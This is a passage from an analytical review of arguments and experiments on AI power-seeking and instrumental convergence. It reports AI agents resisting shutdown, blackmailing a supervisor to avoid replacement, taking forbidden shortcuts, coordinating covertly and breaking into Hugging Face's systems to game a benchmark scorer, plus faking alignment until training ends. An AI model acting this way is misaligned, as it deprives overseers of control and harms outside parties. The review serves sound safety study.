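Premise shifting concerns the role of shutdown in the argument. People who fear catastrophe usually cite shutdown avoidance to answer the objection that we could turn off a system that was trying to disempower us. That answer presupposes that the system is trying to disempower us. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but Thorstad finds little support for this in the theorems. Keeping options open might not require disempowering anyone, as Gallow argued, and an agent could seek POWER to save the whales. A better-informed agent would judge more accurately whether taking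 resources from people would serve its goals, but the answer would still depend on those goals and on how people would respond.

A threat is durable if designers could not easily remove it. Suppose they replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent does something like counting sheep. It can move freely within this "Dreamland" but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough to contain copies of the options outside, then by the same theorem most reward functions favour going in. The robot that could choose among many versions of Off was in this position, and with 18 versions it leaves the Dock for only a tenth of reward functions. Thorstad says defenders of the theorems can either accept that teaching agents about Dreamland would solve the problem or say that a sophisticated agent would value all these states alike. In the second case, he argues,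 counting states was never a good guide to behaviour.

The second answer is less of a problem for a defender than Thorstad suggests. If the robot values every kind of sheep-counting equally, the 18 states count as one, and the robot again leaves for two thirds of reward functions. A defender can therefore still count states, as long as two states are counted separately only when the agent cares about the difference between them. But that requires an assumption about the agent's motives, and the theorems were attractive largely because they seemed to need none. Giving the agent more knowledge wouldn't remove the need for this assumption, because the agent could know every difference between two ways of counting sheep and be indifferent to all of them.

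Motivational inertness is the most serious of the three, because no amount of competence removes it. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down. It would keep running under most permutations of its values, but it acts on the values it has. The permutations are informative only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad gives the example of his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would rob her, but Thorstad could not easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of harmful permutations without making him any more dangerous.

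Thorstad's positive case is weaker. He expects a superintelligent agent with reasonably good training to learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But the agent might learn that people believe this without being motivated by it. As evidence about current systems, he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, but this was one conversation in which the model had no way to act. Thorstad grants that training can instil unintended goals. For example, one agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he argues that no known case comes close to what catastrophe would require, and that many of the cases involve very simple systems.

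### Ngo and Turner on optimal policies

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had raised a related gap with Turner in an online exchange. Turner claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. Ngo answered that this depends on how the agent develops. He said that a highly intelligent planner without goals would probably acquire such goals if trained on a random reward function, but a randomly initialised neural network would more likely get stuck early, without forming anything we would call a goal. Turner agreed that the path of training matters and said he had been discussing optimal policies.

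Ngo then argued that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. The policy that maximized a human's reproductive success would be the best possible arrangement of neurons, and a person who had it would probably be born knowing vast amounts of information. That policy has no bearing on what people do. Turner disagreed, writing that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, though he conceded that these proofs cover simple table-based methods nobody uses for serious work. He also thought optimal behaviour was a simplified first problem, easier to study than near-optimal behaviour. In his view, anyone who expects a design to be unsafe at the optimum but safe in practice should have a strong account of why.

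Ngo doubted that the simplification helped. He knew almost nothing about optimal play in the strategy game StarCraft, but he was confident that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world. In his view, an optimal policy for a large environment is more like a cheat sheet than a skill, and the two look alike only in very simple cases. Turner compared his method to the way a physicist might treat a cow as a sphere and then add the differences that matter. Ngo replied that assuming optimality was like giving the sphere infinite weight, which would make the model predict a black hole.

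Turner next suggested studying the policies that a given algorithm produces, as in the later definition of POWER relative to pol. He agreed that we shouldn't expect a real agent to find every convoluted series of movements that would serve its goals. But he argued that a capable algorithm should be able to find a better plan than shutdown for most randomly drawn reward functions, because even humans can.

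That answers the complaint about impossible competence, at least where staying on is easy. Ngo's last point was that instrumental convergence concerns what an agent does after training to pursue the goals it has learned, which may look nothing like a random reward function. Perhaps neural networks easily learn to follow rules but have difficulty learning to plan for outcomes. Turner agreed that this mattered but remained "highly skeptical" that the idealised theory made people reason worse.

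He later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been right, and that his own failure to listen was a serious error that had made his work much less useful. In 2023 he described one of his posts on the theorems as correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment. He stressed that the reward function usually serves to compute updates to the network during training and isn't a goal that the network has.

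Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology", meaning an agent's own ratings of the outcomes in its model of the world. On this reading, they apply to a trained agent only if it plans by rating outcomes, if the options in its model include the copies the theorems require, and if training could about as easily have produced the permuted ratings. Greater knowledge can help meet the second condition by adding options to the model. It doesn't show that the third condition holds, and that is the assumption Thorstad attacks.

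### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to bring training into the theorem. They let the agent's learned goal differ from the reward function its trainers used, though for simplicity they represent that goal as a reward function too. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's behaviour is optimal in the states it visited during training. They assume the agent learns a goal chosen uniformly at random from this set.

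Their example is CoinRun, a video game whose training levels all have a coin at the end. The agent's behavior in training fits either of two goals, reaching the coin or reaching the end of the level. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The theorem concerns an agent that arrives in a state it never saw in training. One action there leads to shutdown, and the others lead to further unseen states. Training put no constraint on the rewards of any of these states, so swapping them gives another training-compatible goal. Let x be the reward of shutdown, which the agent collects only once, and let r be the reward of some other state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. V is the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits discounted, and V is above 1 if γ is high enough. If shutdown is optimal, then

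γx ≥ γrV > γr,

so x is greater than r. After the two rewards change places, shutdown is worth only γr, while returning again and again to the other state is worth γxV, which is more. Each revisitable state provides a swap of this kind, and each swap puts the high reward x in a different place. With n such states, the n-to-1 theorem of Turner and Tadepalli therefore applies, and at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

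Suppose the household robot starts at the Dock of an unfamiliar house with the usual map. It can visit the Kitchen from the first step onward, so the Kitchen's V is 1/(1 − γ). It can visit the Workshop from the second step onward, so the Workshop's V is γ/(1 − γ), which is above 1 only if γ is above 0.5. When γ is above 0.5, n is 2, and the robot leaves the Dock under at least two thirds of its possible goals.

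The result depends heavily on whether the robot receives the reward for shutdown once or repeatedly. In the model of Turner and colleagues, the robot goes on collecting the reward of Off forever, and with uniform rewards and γ = 0.9 it leaves for 65 per cent of reward functions. If it collects that reward only once, it leaves for more than 99 per cent, because almost any reward it can collect repeatedly is worth more than one it collects once. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that all of them are negative, doesn't change the figure in Turner's model. But if the robot collects the reward of Off only once, it now leaves for only about 6.5 per cent of reward functions, since switching off ends its losses. Krakovna and Kramar assume non-negative rewards, but nobody knows whether the learned goals of real systems have a natural zero, or on which side of it most outcomes would fall.

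Their list also includes a high discount rate, finite sets of states and actions, and a new situation from which the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. It omits an assumption about competence that the proof requires. Krakovna and Kramar define the agent's policy as optimal on the training data, but the agent must also choose optimally for its learned goal in a place it has never been. To do that, it must know where its actions lead. If the robot doesn't realise that the new house has a Workshop, n falls to 1 and the guarantee falls to one half.

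The assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely is harder to defend than any of this. In CoinRun, the agent carried a simple pattern over from its training levels, which we would have no reason to expect if unseen states had unrelated rewards. Real training probably shapes an agent's goals in unfamiliar situations, for better or worse, but in the theorem it has no influence on how the agent values any outcome it can still reach. The theorem shows that optimal behaviour throughout training is compatible with many goals that favour avoiding shutdown, but not how likely training is to produce one of them, so Thorstad's objection still applies.

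### When an agent stays safe in a slightly different environment

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, study small changes in an agent's environment rather than completely new environments. They start with an agent that does not resist shutdown, for whatever reason, and work out when that behaviour persists after the change. One such agent receives negative rewards everywhere except in shutdown, which makes it fairly safe but useless because it switches itself off at once.

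Their first result covers near-optimal policies. An environment is (N, ε)-safe if, from any starting state, every policy within ε of optimal reaches a set of inescapable "safe states", such as shutdown, in at most N steps on average. The household robot's map fails this test under every reward function because the robot can't get from the Kitchen back to Off. If an environment is (N, ε)-safe, any sufficiently similar environment is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that none of its unsafe states closely resembles a safe one. The tolerance shrinks because the values of policies differ slightly between the two environments.

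To measure similarity, they compare a state s in one environment with a state s′ in the other:

d(s, s′) = max over a of [c_R · |R(s, a) − R′(s′, a)| + c_T · W(P(s, a), P′(s′, a))]

The first term compares the rewards for action a. The second compares the probabilities of the next states. W measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one set of probabilities into the other, with the distance between states given by the same d. The weights c_R and c_T add to 1. Two states are therefore close if they offer similar rewards now and lead to similar futures. The environments are within δ of each other if every state in each has a counterpart within δ in the other.

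The proviso about lookalike states rules out what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". In their example, the robot's off switch puts it into a standby state, where one available action earns a tiny reward and has a one-in-a-thousand chance per step of waking it up. The robot would lie still for a thousand steps on average and then carry on. Making the chance smaller brings standby as close as we like to true shutdown, but the robot still never shuts down for good. Gunter and colleagues describe this as deceptive behaviour, but in their construction every route that used to end in shutdown now leads to standby. No policy could shut the robot down, so the example is at least as much about a faulty switch as about a deceptive robot.

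The guarantee is limited even without lookalikes. The permitted change may be extremely small. An agent can resist shutdown for a while and still count as safe if it stops in the end. Adding a one-in-N chance of shutdown to every step makes any environment "safe" within N steps on average, whatever the agent does in the meantime. In the worst case, doubling the number of states in both environments also multiplies the time needed to compute the distance more than thirtyfold.

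Their second result needs no optimality and no reward function. It treats a language model as a fixed policy whose actions are the tokens (pieces of text) it can produce. A state consists of the model's internal representation of its input and facts about the world that the model can't observe. A small change in this representation changes the probabilities of the next token only slightly, so if inputs in use differ little from inputs in testing, the probability of shutting down can fall only by a bounded amount. The bound depends on how quickly the model's behaviour settles into a final state, because small changes accumulate with each token. If a change in the inputs shifts 0.1 per cent of the probability at each token, then over a hundred tokens it could alter the outcome in up to about 10 per cent of cases.

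| Result | Competence assumed | Knowledge assumed | Change covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and Kramar | Optimal for the learned goal, even in a new situation | The agent knows where its actions lead there | Only unseen states within reach |
| Gunter and colleagues, near-optimal policies | Close to optimal in the new environment | Researchers know the reward function the agent optimises | Small changes in rewards and transitions |
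| Gunter and colleagues, fixed policies | None | Researchers know the policy, and the agent sees only its input | Small changes in inputs and transitions |

Most real deployments lie between a slight change and complete novelty, and neither paper has a result for these cases. Gunter and colleagues also think it extremely unlikely that any agent will be near-optimal for real-world goals, though they consider it possible in limited settings such as chess. They don't require the agent to observe its whole environment, because they define optimality by the reward it actually gets. But they point out that no guarantee is possible if the agent knows for certain whether it is being tested.

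Ngo worries about this case. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which he co-wrote, describes a system with broad unintended goals that behaves well only while it expects its supervisors to penalise misbehaviour. Its good behaviour earns high reward, so training reinforces the goals behind it. Once the system detects that training is over, it seeks power more openly. Ngo and Turner therefore did not disagree about whether trained systems might seek power. Ngo's own argument starts from learned goals and assumes an agent that knows a good deal about its situation, and the more such an agent knows, the less informative its test results are.

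### Predicting choices without knowing the goal

The philosopher Christian Tarsney partly defends instrumental convergence against Gallow and against Thorstad's 2024 paper. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* he drops the assumption that agents add up rewards over time. His agents maximise expected utility in a decision tree, and he defines their power as the set of lotteries they can bring about, where a lottery gives the probability of each final outcome. He compares two positions, A and B, in four ways and proves how an agent with randomly generated utilities would choose between them.

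| A gives more power than B if | A random agent chooses A |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and more | More often than B |
| B's lotteries all lie strictly inside the set that A offers | Almost certainly |
| A offers a relabelled copy of every lottery in B, and more | At least as often as B |
| The relabelled copies all lie strictly inside the set that A offers | More often than B |

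The relabelled copies serve the same purpose as in the theorems about optimal policies. The second row yields near-certainty because an agent in position A, whatever its preferences, can improve slightly on any lottery in B by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Tarsney admits that real choices rarely meet the conditions in the first two rows, since most actions close off some possibilities that other actions leave open.

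He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random. In the other, it can triple the odds of any one outcome, raising its probability to 3/12 and leaving each of the rest at 1/12. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the other nine always gets its way by eliminating the bad one, but only 11 times in 12 by tripling the odds of a good one. An agent that wants exactly one outcome gets it a quarter of the time by tripling its odds, but only a ninth of the time by eliminating another. Neither position is more powerful for agents in general. Better planning wouldn't change this, because these agents already choose perfectly and know all the odds. To predict which position an agent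 will prefer, an observer needs to know what kind of goal it has.

The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position, whatever the agent's goal, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Whether an agent tries for it then depends on the risk. Suppose its best outcome is worth 1, a failed attempt leaves it with its worst outcome, worth 0, and not trying is worth u. It should try if its chance of success is greater than u. An agent that expects 0.5 without trying needs a chance above 50 per cent, while one that is nearly satisfied at 0.95 needs a chance above 95 per cent. A more capable agent has a better chance of success, so here competence does make an agent more likely to pursue what would serve its goal. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental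 convergence in a world where no one can hope for such power and trying for it has significant downsides.

Carlsmith, whose argument about power-seeking is Thorstad's target, has come to a similar view. He now calls the discussion of instrumental convergence one of the weakest parts of his 2021 report. For AI systems that could not take over both easily and by many different methods, he sees no very clean argument that they will seek power in harmful ways. He instead lists difficulties in controlling their goals, abilities and circumstances, which he finds more worrying the easier takeover becomes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still give the thesis a larger role. Replying to critics of their work, they keep instrumental convergence among their main challenges to the hope of aligning AI with human values.

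An agent can gain even near-absolute power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody has lost any. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other, so whether an AI system's pursuit of power would disempower people depends again on what the system wants. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and he allows that training might reliably produce systems with little inclination to seek power.

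## Experiments with language-model agents

The theorems can't predict what a particular trained system will do without assumptions about its goals, but researchers can test such a system directly. Most recent experiments use language-model agents, which are language models connected to tools so that the text they produce can run commands or change files. The researchers give the agent a task and set it up so that avoiding shutdown, taking resources or getting round a control would help the agent finish. They then count how often the agent does any of these things. These experiments test a narrower claim than Bostrom's, because the researchers supply the goal and the goal ends with the task.

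### Orders to stop an unfinished task

Thorstad (2026) examines an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which he considers the most comprehensive on shutdown, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

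Schlatter and colleagues then varied the instructions. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the prompt added that it should comply even if doing so interfered with the task. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

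The first prompt told the models to solve the problems but didn't say whether shutdown mattered more. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same environment and attributed its resistance to a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. The resistance stopped once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first. According to Thorstad, the DeepMind team also eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down, and separately by explaining that a more capable system would replace them. Telling an agent that it will be replaced should not reduce its resistance if it values survival for its own sake.

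A model that avoids shutdown only because the maths is unfinished is still avoiding shutdown as a means to an end. The replies show that the tendency was narrow and that clear instructions could override it, but they don't rule out a weaker general tendency. Thorstad adds that the task involved no significant harm and that most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from Grok 4.

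A model may also keep working after a shutdown request because it doubts that the request is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models to respond. The models could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check whether a trusted operator had signed the request. The recordings covered 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with coding agents). With six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption, this made 63,000 tests.

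The agents failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. In a smaller set of runs, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read. The correct response was to ignore these requests. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Did not comply, check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped for a fake request (out of 32) |
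|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Comparing runs with and without a check comes close to varying the accuracy of an agent's information while keeping its task the same. Without a check, Fable 5 ignored almost all the fake requests to stop but also nearly a quarter of the genuine ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all the genuine requests but also most of the fake ones. A low rate of resistance can therefore mean that a model stops for anyone. However, the runs without a check also didn't mention a trusted operator and interrupted each task at fewer points, so the check may not explain all of the difference.

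Some resistance remained even when the models had better information. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, there were about 300 cases, or one in every 200 tests, in which they carried on after a check had confirmed the request. Some explained that they had work to finish or submit. In other cases, the models hadn't checked. On Terminal-Bench, they called the request suspicious in 38.6 per cent of the non-compliant responses, but used the check in few of those.

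The method measures only how a model responds to a request it has already received. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that persuaded its operator not to make the request would count as fully compliant.

### Useful shortcuts and blocked routes

If agents take forbidden shortcuts for instrumental reasons, they should take them more often when the shortcuts are more useful. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this with seven computing tasks. Each had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving cloud credits from another team's budget or disabling the controls that would end a training run. The prompt did not mention the shortcut, so the agent had to find it among the files and tools. Ten models attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, making 1,680 runs.

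The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The table converts the published differences between conditions into counts.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut (out of 210) |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, but with a vague rule | 14 |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Success critical, with the agent's existence at issue | 3 |
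| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Permission was the same in the conditions with 17 cases and 1 case, so the difference is good evidence that usefulness matters. Blocking the official route had the largest effect. Raising the stakes had no apparent effect, which is surprising if the agents were weighing the value of success against the downside of breaking a rule, although a modest effect could go undetected with counts this small.

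Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed all 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 the agent took a shortcut to try to do the task. In 74 of these the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document stating the limits before it acted. Ignorance of the rule therefore explains few of the cases. The two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. All ten models faced the same tasks and incentives, so the difference must come from the models themselves, perhaps from their training.

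The researchers then repeated the blocked condition with the Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common. The agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. The number fell to 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck, and a reminder of the policy had the same effect. Giving an agent an acceptable option can thus make it less likely to seek power, as in the earlier examples where an agent discovered something useful that required no extra resources.

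### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Some of these rates may reflect little more than obedience to the prompt. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) tested six versions of the Qwen3 model on InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark of 76 written scenarios on topics such as evading shutdown, copying oneself and avoiding monitoring. Each prompt had one of two endings added. One urged the model to complete its objective without interruption and to keep control of the resources it needed. The other forbade deception, copying itself and resisting shutdown. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed an instrumental strategy.

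For the larger of the two versions tuned to follow instructions, the rate was 81.69 per cent with the first ending and 2.82 per cent with the second. The gap shows how easily a prompt can shift the model's answers in either direction. It doesn't show what the model would do if nobody raised the subject, because neither ending is neutral. The answers are also only text, and a model might not carry out a strategy it endorses in writing.

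Hoscilowicz also compared models of different sizes, using size as a rough proxy for general capability. Under the forbidding ending, the instruction-tuned model with 30 billion parameters had a slightly lower rate than the one with 4 billion (2.82 against 4.23 per cent), a difference of one scenario. Under the encouraging ending, its rate was higher (81.69 against 71.83 per cent). He warns against reading much into differences of a few points, and these results do not clearly show that capability alone raises or lowers the tendency.

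Safety training also complicates the measurement. Under the forbidding ending, the same 30-billion-parameter model refused about a fifth of the scenarios, citing safety or ethics. Refusals lower the measured rate, but researchers cannot tell from a refusal whether the model would have found the strategy useful for the task.

Models also learn from human writing, which includes many stories about characters who fight to survive and protect their friends. Fortune (2026) describes University of California experiments in which models acted to preserve other AI models, and did so more often when they knew that other models existed. One suggested explanation is that the models reproduce patterns in human data. Such an agent might resist shutdown even when staying on serves none of its goals. Imitation alone does not easily explain why agents in *Instrumental Choices* took a permitted shortcut 17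 times when it was useful and once when it wasn't, but it could explain much of the behaviour in more dramatic scenarios.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) shows that the framing of a dramatic scenario can greatly affect an agent's behaviour. In a simulated world with too little energy for two agents, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 per cent of trials, but in only 16.7 per cent when the prompt presented the situation as a game. These figures are consistent with five and one out of six trials, so they are very imprecise. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini faced the same shortage but never attacked under either prompt.

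Some scenarios also tell the model that self-preservation is an option. The prompt in *Survive at All Costs* (2026) gives the model two strategies to choose from. The model must also write both the thoughts it would show to users and its "true inner thoughts", which suggests that a hidden motive is part of the exercise. Because the model can choose self-preservation without discovering it, the result is little evidence of how an agent would behave if it didn't know the option existed.

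The same problem affects Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", in which models act against the organisation they work for. In one scenario, which Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to Anthropic's own account, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to take such harmful actions. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion, and at the time it knew of no such case in real use.

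The emails present the threat alongside a way to prevent it, so the study is evidence of what models do with an obvious option, and much weaker evidence of how often they would find one themselves. *SchemeArena* (2026) could separate the two because it tests what agents do voluntarily and, separately, what they can do with guidance. If agents rarely did something voluntarily but usually succeeded with guidance, they either hadn't thought of it or had decided against it. To tell which, the experiment would need another condition that mentions the option without recommending it.

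A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or it may act as the scenario seems to call for. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 clear remarks about being tested in their 1,680 transcripts, ten of them in runs without the shortcut. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 0.975 for Terminal-Bench and 0.788 for tests built from developers' real conversations. The second figure is close to the 0.807 they gave to transcripts of genuine use. Tests built from real conversations are therefore harder for an outside judge to recognise, although the models under test may notice other cues.

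### Agents that attacked Hugging Face to pass a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks, when hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of an internal research model, and the rest of GPT-5.6 Sol.

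The agents were trying to get a passing score. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be solved in the intended way, and most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues infer that the main motive for the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents gained access to another company's computers for a very narrow purpose. This resembles the condition in *Instrumental Choices* with the most shortcuts, where the official route was blocked.

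A mistaken belief also played a large part. The agents could already produce the expected answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. If they had known what the scorer checked, they would probably have had much less reason to attack anyone. The household robot with an imaginary Garage on its map wasted its effort on a wall, but these agents' error led them to gain access to other people's systems.

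Most of the agents did not have to discover the plan themselves. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. This fits the earlier point that being told about an option can replace a long search for it. But it isn't a controlled test of knowledge, because many of the agents that found the board were already looking for ways to cheat. Tens of thousands of agents took part in the experiments, and those that never found the board might have responded differently.

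Self-preservation explains little of the agents' behaviour. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments that might help the others, which is hard to reconcile with each agent maximising its own score. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and they tended to help their peers. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this.

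The inferences about motive come largely from the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. The investigators caught errors in that analysis and expect that others remain. They did not examine how training produced the behaviour.

### Why task length does not measure planning depth

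None of these experiments varied only the agent's planning horizon, though others may have. Biyani and colleagues came closest by comparing interruptions at different points in a recording. A short-sighted agent should resist interruption more when the end is near, just as the agent in the earlier example wouldn't start an investment but would finish one.

On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2 per cent in the last. On Terminal-Bench it peaked at 4.5 per cent around the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end, while SWE-chat showed no clear trend. But position in the recording doesn't measure how much work remains, and it affects more than the distance to the goal. On Terminal-Bench, for instance, models questioned the request's authenticity less often in later interruptions.

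METR publishes a measure called the time horizon, which is easy to mistake for planning depth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert would need, so it measures the task's difficulty and not how long the model can work alone or how far ahead it looks. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to each model's results on over a hundred software tasks. In the form that METR (2026) gives, the time horizon for a success rate p is

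h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is only 2 hours.

A model's time horizon can grow without any change in how far it plans. Suppose a task consists of 100 steps, each step depends only on the one before it, and any error fails the task. An agent that looks only one step ahead will succeed half the time with an error rate of about 0.69 per cent per step. If its error rate falls to about 0.35 per cent, it will succeed half the time at tasks of 200 steps while still looking only one step ahead. An agent could also make excellent long-term plans but have a short time horizon because it keeps making mistakes in carrying them out.

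The most recent model on METR's public chart is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added on 8 May 2026. METR estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimates below that limit are also very uncertain. In a January 2026 note, one of the measure's developers (METR, 2026) cites an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. He adds that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that the tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration.

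METR's agents can use tools and respond to the results. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a different set of tasks, which the model must complete without writing out its reasoning. It roughly estimates GPT-6 Astra's 50 per cent horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, although the model has nearly reached the top of the scale. This horizon may be closer to measuring what a model can work out before it acts, but it still measures human working time, and a task that takes a person half an hour doesn't necessarily involve looking far ahead.
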